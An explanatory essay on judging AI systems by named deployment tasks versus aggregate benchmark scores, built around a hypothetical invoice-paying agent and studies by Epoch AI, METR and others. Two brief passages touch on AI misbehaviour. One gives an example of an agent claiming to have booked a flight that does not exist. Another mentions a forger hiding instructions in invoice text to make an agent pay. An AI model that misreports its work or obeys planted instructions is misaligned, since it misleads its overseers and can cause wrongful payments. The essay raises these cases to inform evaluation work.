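# Judging AI systems by named deployment tasks or by overall benchmark scores

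## Two ways to judge what an AI system can do

argmin's *Benchmarking Culture* defines the evaluation of an AI system as the difference between "articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance", a definition adapted from research on social programmes. Evaluators commonly articulate those expectations in one of two ways. They can run the system on a broad standard test and report an overall score, which readers compare with the scores of other systems. Or they can name the job the system will do, write down what counts as doing it acceptably, and test that.

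The public mostly sees overall scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that companies now promote their models mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they highlight selected test results. Regulators use such tests too. Reuel notes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such a risk have extra obligations.

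### From test items to a single number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many AI systems to compare them. An item may be a multiple-choice question, a maths problem, or a piece of office work on a simulated computer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent a more abstract ability. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning an answer is counted as correct only if it equals the stored answer.

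A grader is the person, program or model that applies the rule and decides whether an output is acceptable. A few lines of code can check for an exact match, but grading a written explanation takes a human expert or a second language model working from a list of criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the trade-offs. Code is fast and cheap but can reject a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. A model can grade free text, but someone must check its grades against human ones. Expert judgment is the standard for the other two methods, but it is slow and expensive.

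The scoring rule can change a system's result a lot. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether AI systems can finish office workflows that run across several applications. Each workflow has a list of checks. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the official score counts a workflow only if every check passes, while a second, diagnostic score gives the fraction of checks passed. A system that passed nine out of ten checks on every workflow would have an official score of 0% and a diagnostic score of 90%.

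The overall score is the average of the item results, so a system that answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly scores 90%. A plain average counts every item equally, however much or little a mistake on it would matter in practice. Bean and colleagues point out that the items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so how the makers picked them affects how far the score holds for the rest.

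An aggregate score combines results from many items or benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a prominent example, the firm's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 groups nine benchmarks into four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The machine-learning writer Raschka lists the model Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The overall score depends on the weights Artificial Analysis chose. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, the model would score 30.9. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis used different categories and weighted them 30, 20, 30 and 20 percent.

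Epoch AI, a research group, also combines many benchmarks into one general measure, its Capabilities Index. The group's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that this is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in nominally different fields. The reason for this pattern is still unsettled.

A score of 26 or 90 means little without a comparison, such as another system's score or a human baseline, which is the result that qualified people get on the same tasks under the same grading. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with people who review legal invoices. Both were asked to flag violations and to approve or dispute each invoice, and the models' instructions mirrored the reviewers' written guidelines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large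 Language Models* (2026) notes in its guidance for outside evaluators that, without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether 10% is a poor result or a strong one.

### An invoice agent and its job

Suppose an accounts office receives about 2,000 supplier invoices a month, and a vendor offers it an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. The agent would find the purchase order for each invoice (the record of what the office agreed to buy, and at what price) and compare the two. If they agree and the sum is under $1,000, the agent would release the payment. It would send larger sums to a clerk, along with doubtful cases such as a price that differs from the order, a supplier with new bank details, or an invoice that looks like one already paid. The finance manager wants to know whether she can let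 the agent release the small payments without review.

Accounts payable consists of ordinary tasks. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate functions for reading invoices, checking them against purchase orders, spotting duplicates and making payments.

The manager's question concerns a deployment task: a specific piece of work that a system would do for identified users under stated conditions. "Accounting" is far too wide to be one. "Invoice processing" is closer, but someone still has to add whose invoices, in which accounting software, up to what limit, and who is there to take the doubtful cases. A requirement is a written condition that the work must meet to be acceptable. The office might write down these:

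- Of every thousand payments the agent releases, at most one goes to the wrong supplier, for the wrong amount, or out twice.
- No payment of $1,000 or more leaves without a clerk's approval.
- Any change of bank details goes to the clerk, whatever the sum.
- The clerk gets no more than 200 sound invoices a month to check needlessly.

A task-level assessment checks whether a system meets the requirements of a named deployment task. The manager would get four answers, one for each line, and no ranking.

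### What the office learns from a 90% score

Suppose the vendor replies that the agent scores 90% on a finance benchmark. The manager would need to know what that benchmark tests. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a Finance & Accounting Index that gives 30% of the weight to multi-step work, such as building spreadsheets and running analyses, and 25% to business knowledge, including recall of facts in accounting and corporate finance. The weights reflect how often real tasks in the field require each capability. That is reasonable for finance as a whole, but a model gains points for knowledge it would hardly need to match an invoice to an order.

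A benchmark made up only of invoices is closer to a deployment task but still doesn't fully match it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, includes a task in which the agent must flag supplier invoices that a person should stop and review. The agent is scored on 60 invoices against four weighted objectives. Flag accuracy is the share of all flag-or-pass decisions that are right. Flag recall is the share of faulty invoices that the agent catches, and it is scored separately because a missed fault is the costly error in this work. The other two objectives are naming the type of fault and giving a usable reason.

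Two hypothetical agents take such a test, in which 15 (an invented number) of the 60 invoices are faulty. Both get full marks for fault types and reasons. Agent A misses four faulty invoices and raises no false alarms. Agent B catches every faulty invoice but also flags 20 sound ones.

| Objective | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag accuracy | 0.3 | 56 of 60 right: 0.28 | 40 of 60 right: 0.20 |
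| Flag recall | 0.3 | 11 of 15 caught: 0.22 | 15 of 15 caught: 0.30 |
| Fault classification | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reason quality | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both agents score 90%, so the manager can't tell them apart by their total scores. In the office, Agent A would let more than a quarter of the faulty invoices through, while Agent B would send nearly half of the sound ones to the clerk. The manager could accept Agent B if the clerk has time, but she should probably reject Agent A.

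The score also doesn't measure whether payments go out correctly, because the benchmark's agent flags invoices but releases no money. Anthropic separates an agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the actual state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Results also vary from run to run, so an agent that handles an invoice correctly on Monday may fail on the same invoice on Tuesday.

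### Models, systems and kinds of claim

The vendor's 90% may have been measured on a different system from the one the office would install. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A harness is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, retries) that makes it a working system. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model may catch a duplicate invoice if the harness lets it look up past payments, but will miss it otherwise.

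*TRACE* (2026) illustrates this kind of failure with an agent that handles a $45,000 invoice. The agent follows a written procedure that doesn't include a check with the procurement department for sums under $50,000. Company policy now requires that check above $25,000, but nobody has updated the procedure. The agent finds a purchase order for the right amount and accepts the match. It also misses a field in the supplier's record that calls for procurement review, because the procedure doesn't tell it to look there. A more capable model might have noticed the field, but updating the procedure would have fixed the underlying problem, which no test of the model alone would have found.

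The deployed system also includes people. If the clerk approves everything in the queue without reading it, the rule about doubtful cases protects nobody.

Judgements about a system can also concern either its capability, meaning what it can do, or its safety, meaning the harm it may cause through error, its own tendencies or misuse. For the invoice agent, a capability judgement might address whether it can recognise a forged invoice, and a safety judgement whether a forger can get it to pay by hiding instructions in the invoice text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes capability tests from propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and from safeguard tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

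Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it claims to measure. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues use the example of a puzzle site that congratulates its users on being smarter than most chief executives, even though speed at sudoku is a poor measure of intelligence. Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts performance in actual use. An invoice test has predictive validity if the agents that do well on it make few wrong payments in the office. A test can forecast performance well without measuring what it claims to measure, and the finance manager would be happy to use such a test.

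Reuel shows how people can use one benchmark score to support several different claims. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Anthropic reported a score of 87% on it as evidence of "graduate level reasoning" in its model Opus 4.5. Someone might cite that score to claim that the model reasons like a graduate student, can write a research paper, or can help with school homework. The claim about reasoning needs evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning (construct validity), and Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions in three subjects can provide it. The other two claims are predictions, and each would need its own check against real papers or real homework.

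### The case for each

An overall score costs the office almost nothing, since somebody else has usually run the test already. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but grants that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. Every system faces the same items under the same rule, so the manager can cut a long list of products to a few. The items existed before the vendor met this customer, so the vendor can't choose cases that make its agent look good for this sale. The vendor can still choose which benchmarks to mention, a habit that Baack and colleagues describe.

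Testing a named task bears more directly on the decision. If the requirement is at most one bad payment in a thousand, the test counts bad payments. It can also include the messy parts of a job. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas real work often depends on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. But the office has to pay someone to collect old invoices, settle the right answer for each, run the agent on a safe copy of the accounting system and grade what it does. The result is also narrow. It is of little use to a hospital across town, or to the office itself for judging how the agent would handle expense claims. And leaving handwritten invoices out of the task description would improve the agent's record,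 so it matters who writes the description.

Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, traces much of the quarrel over benchmarks to two uses of the same number. A developer uses a score as a compass, to see whether a change made the model better, so the score can be wrong in absolute terms as long as it ranks the versions correctly. A buyer or regulator needs a certificate that the system is good enough. Mistakes also affect different people. A developer misled by a benchmark loses a training cycle, while an unready system that passes usually harms people who had no part in the test. The finance manager is asking for a certificate. Koyejo thinks the field mostly doesn't yet know how to build one for open-ended systems in real use, and a test doesn't become one merely because it starts from a named task. The test has to predict what the agent will do with next month's invoices better than the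 vendor's 90% does, by enough to justify its cost.

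## What an overall score supports, and where it stops

The vendor's 90% is an average over the items in one benchmark. Many of the overall scores the finance manager could look up combine several benchmarks, and how an evaluator combines them can change which system ranks first.

### How evaluators combine results

The simplest way is a weighted mean. If a system scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ on n benchmarks, and the evaluator gives them weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1, then

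overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Apart from the weights, this method treats ten points on one benchmark as equal to ten points on another, even if one is much harder or uses a different scale. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, illustrate the problem with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. System A has the best mean because its total is the lowest (16.72, against 19.61 for B and 20.23 for C). Its lead comes from a single task on which scores range from 10 to 15, while scores on three of the other tasks stay below 1. Without that task, C would come first and A last.

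A rank combination avoids the problem by keeping only the order of the systems on each task. Colombo and colleagues favour the Kemeny consensus, the overall order that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it can take too much computation when there are many systems, so they approximate it with a Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks and sorts the totals. In their example C has a total of 11, B has 12 and A has 13, which reverses the order given by the mean. They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Reversing it on between two and five tasks was enough to make the mean put more than three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order, while their best rank method didn't do that badly until the order was reversed on ten or eleven. The drawback is that ranks discard the distances between scores, so a system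 gains as much from winning by one point as from winning by forty, and coming first doesn't mean that it is good enough.

A latent-ability model assumes that scores depend on an underlying ability that nobody can observe directly, and it estimates that ability from the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is of this kind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The formula is

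expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, and this is the number that Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, α, controls how sharply the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty, and e is the constant 2.718. When C equals D the exponent is zero, so the model should score 50%. Epoch gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

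| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point increase in ECI corresponds to an increase of 20 percentage points on the first benchmark and 47 on the second. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well near its difficulty level, but models far above that level all score close to 100%, and those far below it close to 0%.

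Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from one large table of results. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as enough other models connect them. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% credible interval, a range that should contain its true position with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that its absolute values mean nothing by themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark under any setting, so an office that runs the same model with less thinking time to save money may get worse results than the index suggests.

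### How far results on different benchmarks agree

An overall score can stand in for many benchmark results only if those results rise and fall together, and to a large extent they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a maths benchmark is nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as to its rank on another maths benchmark.

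Principal component analysis measures how much of this agreement a single factor can capture. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance, and the main benchmarks in it all have positive weights of similar size. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks but badly at vision and maths. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude.

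Other collections of scores show a similar structure. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with many cells empty, and found that it is effectively rank two, meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark can reproduce most of the pattern. A researcher can therefore estimate a model's missing scores from a few known ones. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) reports that three components account for about 95% of the total squared size of a table of model ratings by task category, which is a different measure from Epoch's share of variance.

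Epoch describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters to the finance manager because in the deep world, a model with a higher overall score would also be better at invoice matching, even if nobody had trained it on anything similar. Epoch takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths.

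Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 once he controlled for parameter count.

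The manager will be choosing among leading models, which are much closer in capability than a model from 2019 and one from this year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the best models gained 0.55 units a year. A shortlist of leading models therefore spanned less than five months of progress. When models are this close, their particular strengths and weaknesses can easily outweigh the difference in general capability.

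### What an index has predicted

Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They then compared its capability estimates with time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. The researchers used about 60% of the AI models to fit a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. Six of the 18 predicted time horizons better than estimated capability did, but each of those six had data on at most 13 models. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative R² values, meaning they predicted time horizons worse than a constant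 guess would have.

This is good evidence that combining benchmarks gives a steadier measure than picking one. But time horizons are also results on a set of test tasks, so the index has predicted results on one kind of test from results on others. This comparison didn't measure whether models with a higher index made fewer mistakes in a workplace.

The index also fits the benchmarks that go into it. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.81, but this is weaker evidence than a test on new data because those results had helped to set the parameters. The index forecast the general trend reasonably well. A straight line fitted to the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year, when developers widely adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

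Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than expected from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving can ignore these differences, but someone buying a system to read scanned invoices needs to consider them.

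### Equal averages, different decisions

Suppose two models take tests of three kinds of task, and a user needs a score of at least 60 on the third kind.

| Model | First kind | Second kind | Third kind | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 84 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With equal weights, both models average 70, but the user must reject A. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, A leads 84 to 70 but is still unsuitable. If w is the weight on the third kind, A's average is 90 − 60w, so A leads whenever w is less than a third.

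The user might try to solve this by giving the third kind of task a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, which lowers A's average to 42. But another model that scored 100, 100 and 55 would then average 64, which looks like a pass although the model fails the requirement. Unless all the weight goes on one kind of task, a weighted mean lets a strong result on one kind make up for a weak result on another, which a requirement is meant to prevent.

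Ranking the systems doesn't help either, because A wins two of the three tasks and comes first. A latent-ability model also compresses each system into one number, with weights that are harder to see. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would in effect make their method count it twice, even though the questions would be the same. According to Epoch's FAQ, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

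For this user, the three separate scores would have been enough. Publishing them takes no extra work, and some researchers go further and estimate a capability profile, which gives an ability level for each kind of demand. But separate scores help only if one of the tests covered what the user cares about.

### When evidence settles an action

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives the general condition for benchmark evidence to determine the right action. Let E be the evidence that a benchmark records about each candidate, and D the right action for each candidate, such as accept or reject. The evidence determines the action only if some rule φ gives D = φ(E) for every candidate, and such a rule exists exactly when no two candidates with the same evidence need different actions.

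If two candidates have the same evidence but need different actions, any rule that uses only the evidence must treat them alike and will get one of them wrong. If there is no such pair, each value of the evidence goes with one action, and the rule can simply list the action for each value. Mansouri and Arai call the candidates that share the same evidence a fibre, and a fibre is mixed if its members need different actions. Models A and B form a mixed fibre when the only evidence is their average score of 70. When the evidence is all three scores, they no longer share a fibre, and the rule "accept if the third score is at least 60" gives the right action for each.

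Further analysis of the same evidence can't fix the problem, because a more careful average, or a confidence interval calculated from the averages, is still a function of E. The user needs a new measurement or a trustworthy assumption that rules out part of the fibre.

Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on JARVIS, a public collection of materials data. The benchmark evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, which relates to how readily the material forms from its elements. The decision was whether the material's band gap, a property that governs how it conducts electricity, exceeded one electronvolt. A simple policy used the more common answer among materials with similar predicted formation energies. Across 15 public models, with 50 random splits of the data for each, it gave false decisions on 20.3% of materials. A second policy used the similar materials' answer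 only if they all agreed, and otherwise obtained the band gap itself. Its rate of false decisions was 0.128%.

Nearly all of that improvement came from measuring the property in question, because the second policy decided only 2.46% of cases at once and looked up the answer for the rest. Per 100 materials, it needed about 97.5 extra measurements and avoided about 20 false decisions, so it was worthwhile whenever one measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a false decision. The finance manager could do the same calculation for checking an agent's payments by hand.

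Mansouri and Arai ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the choice most evaluators face about where to spend a limited budget. It used 187 of the materials and allowed one additional measurement. A different calculation of the band gap, which correlated at 0.98 with the target, allowed the policy to decide 72.0% of cases, and 0.54% of all cases were false decisions. A measurement resembling the original formation energy allowed it to decide only 15.1%, with 3.69% false. By the same logic, the office would gain little from a second finance benchmark and more from a modest test with duplicate invoices and changed bank details.

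The data in these experiments come mostly from materials science, toxicology and computer vision, and none come from language-model agents. Formation energy was a very poor guide to band gap. In one analysis, the best rule based on it still made 89% as many errors as always giving the more common answer. Language-model benchmarks agree with one another much more closely, so a general score could settle more decisions about language models than formation energy did about band gaps. The error rates from these experiments therefore can't be applied to language models, though the logical condition holds for any kind of evaluation.

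The same score can also be enough to decide on one action but not another. A general index may be enough for drawing up a shortlist, because including a slightly weaker product does the manager little harm. Mansouri and Arai allow for this with a looser version of the condition, which accepts evidence if the best single action for each fibre never loses more than a set amount. The index may not be enough for deciding whether to let an agent release payments without review, because agents with the same index may well differ on that task.

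### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

We have so far treated individual scores as sound measurements of something. Bean and colleagues examined how far benchmark makers justify that assumption. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. After comparing a language model's choices with human ones on a sample of 50, they used the model to screen the remaining papers down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 522 by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

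The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the quality it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the quality they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were for qualities, such as harmlessness, that have many competing definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore gave a widely agreed definition. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

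These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, so it misses most of the newer benchmarks for agents. Even so, the figure for statistical tests is low enough to matter when reading a leaderboard. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that the same model with the same prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 points between harnesses. A reader who sees one model two points ahead of another often can't tell whether the lead is real.

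Combining benchmarks removes some of these faults. Kearns argues that many imperfect tests of mathematical reasoning can together give a better estimate than any one of them, because their individual errors tend to cancel. That works for errors that differ from test to test, but if most of the tests favour tidy, self-contained problems, the average will too.

In a thesis posted online in 2026, Kearns tries to measure construct validity from the scores themselves, using two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If a model's result on one maths benchmark predicts its result on another no better than a trivia quiz would, there are no statistical grounds for a separate "mathematical ability". A strong general factor makes the second condition hard to meet. In a standard factor analysis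 of the 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns found that one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance and partly tracked model size.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the abilities and the abilities influence the scores, and it allows for measurement error. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like Epoch's. This model produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But a version with the curve and without the size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change.

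Kearns also left out each task in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict how the strongest models would do on it. The new model beat an existing method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the improvement in average error came from a single task. It is therefore still unclear whether anyone can reliably extract separate, meaningful abilities from benchmark tables.

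Users can draw modest conclusions from a benchmark even if it is a poor measure of reasoning. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose judging the validity of each claim separately, as Reuel does with the GPQA score. For instance, success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

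The procedure starts by asking whether the claim is about a criterion, which someone can measure directly, or a construct, which is abstract, like reasoning or trustworthiness. The evaluator then checks whether the claim concerns the property that the test measured or a different one, and whether the argument passes through a construct on the way. The longer the step from measurement to claim, the more evidence it needs, and Salaudeen and colleagues sort that evidence into five kinds of validity. Applied to the vendor's finance benchmark, they lead to questions like these:

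| Kind of validity | Question for the vendor |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items include duplicates, changed bank details and the other cases that matter here? |
| Criterion (includes predictive validity) | Do agents with higher scores make fewer wrong payments? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect skill at accounting, or partly something else, such as producing the right output format? |
| External | Would the result hold for this office's suppliers, software and invoice layouts? |
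| Consequential | What happens once buyers rely on the score and vendors start training agents to raise it? |

The vendor would probably argue that the agent did well on the benchmark, so it is good at accounting, so it will pay invoices correctly. That argument relies on a construct, skill at accounting, and both of its steps need evidence. The office can measure a criterion, the number of wrong payments per thousand, in a trial on its own past invoices. It would still need to show that those invoices resemble next month's.

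## Whether naming the task has made judgements more accurate

A trial on past invoices costs the office far more than looking up a score, so the manager has reason to ask whether such trials have given more accurate answers elsewhere. The best evidence comes from software development and medical advice, where researchers have compared test results with results under the standards used in practice or with real users. Another source is an exercise in which AI experts rated occupational tasks without running any system on them.

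### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source software projects. An AI system gets an issue and the project's code, and writes a change to resolve it. Automated tests then determine whether the change works. In the projects themselves, people called maintainers review proposed changes and decide which ones to merge into the official code.

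In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 changes that AI agents had written for the benchmark's issues. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they do in ordinary reviews. They either accepted a change or asked for corrections and gave their main reason. METR told them that people had written some of the changes but did not say which.

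Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with what their project decided years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no correction, because all the human changes passed the tests.

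After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. These figures assume that the maintainers would have refused every change that failed the tests. Tests can reject good changes, but METR found this on only one of the 27 issues where it checked.

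Some refusals were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for changes that passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. A pass rate doesn't show this difference, which matters to a project with strict conventions.

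The issues, models and code were the same under both standards, and only the requirement for acceptance differed. The study therefore shows how much a judgement can depend on who defines "acceptable". An invoice agent could likewise match every test invoice to the right order and still record the payments in a form that the office's auditors reject. The study doesn't show that named tasks give more accurate judgements than benchmark items, because each SWE-bench item is already a real piece of work from a real project.

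The gap also varied a lot between projects. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Subtracting the average gap of 24 points from a test score would still have overestimated acceptance at pytest by about 19 points. Lowering every benchmark score by the same amount is therefore a poor replacement for asking the people who will have to accept the work.

METR draws only cautious conclusions about the models. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study used one harness, and newer models may do better. The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. If the maintainers recognised some of the old human changes, that probably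 favoured the humans and made the adjusted gap too wide.

METR doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models. It did find that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The benchmark may well have tracked progress properly while giving the wrong level, which is the failure one would expect from Koyejo's distinction between a compass and a certificate.

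### Work that is nearly finished

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study published in August 2025, found worse results on harder tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. The human solutions to these issues changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

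They checked each change for missing functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other code quality problems. Only four of the 15 changes had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation faults, three had formatting faults, two had other quality problems, and one lacked part of the core functionality. Most of these faults were about as common in the changes that failed the developers' tests, so passing those tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

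Four is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not maintainers and knew who had written the code. Both projects also have unusually high standards. But METR's list of faults is more useful than its headline figure of zero. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed the tests. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue, so the repair would take about a third as long as the original work. METR describes these estimates as very rough.

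A developer who wants a first draft might be happy with such an agent, but maintainers who want to merge its work without reading it would have to reject the agent. The same difference matters to the finance manager, whose agent might prepare payments for a clerk or release them itself. She could not tell from a test score of 38% or a merge rate of zero which of these jobs the agent could do.

### Forecasts by people who know the work

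METR has also tested what people expect from AI on tasks they know extremely well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Together, the developers listed 246 real issues they wanted to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

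The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so −50% would mean that the work took half as long, and +100% that it took twice as long. Experts in economics and machine learning also forecast S, after reading a detailed description of the study and the projects.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
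|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the work | −24% |
| Developers, after the work | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Work took longer with AI, although everyone had expected it to save time. The 95% confidence interval for the measured increase ran from 2% to 39%.

These developers knew their tasks about as well as anyone could. They had chosen the issues, understood the code and considered each issue separately, but they still got the direction of the average effect wrong. Doing the work didn't correct their impression, and the error emerged through measurement. Naming a task precisely evidently doesn't make someone's judgement of it accurate. The developers were closer than the outside experts, and knowing the tasks may have helped them. But the groups differed in other ways too, and the experts forecast only the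 overall average.

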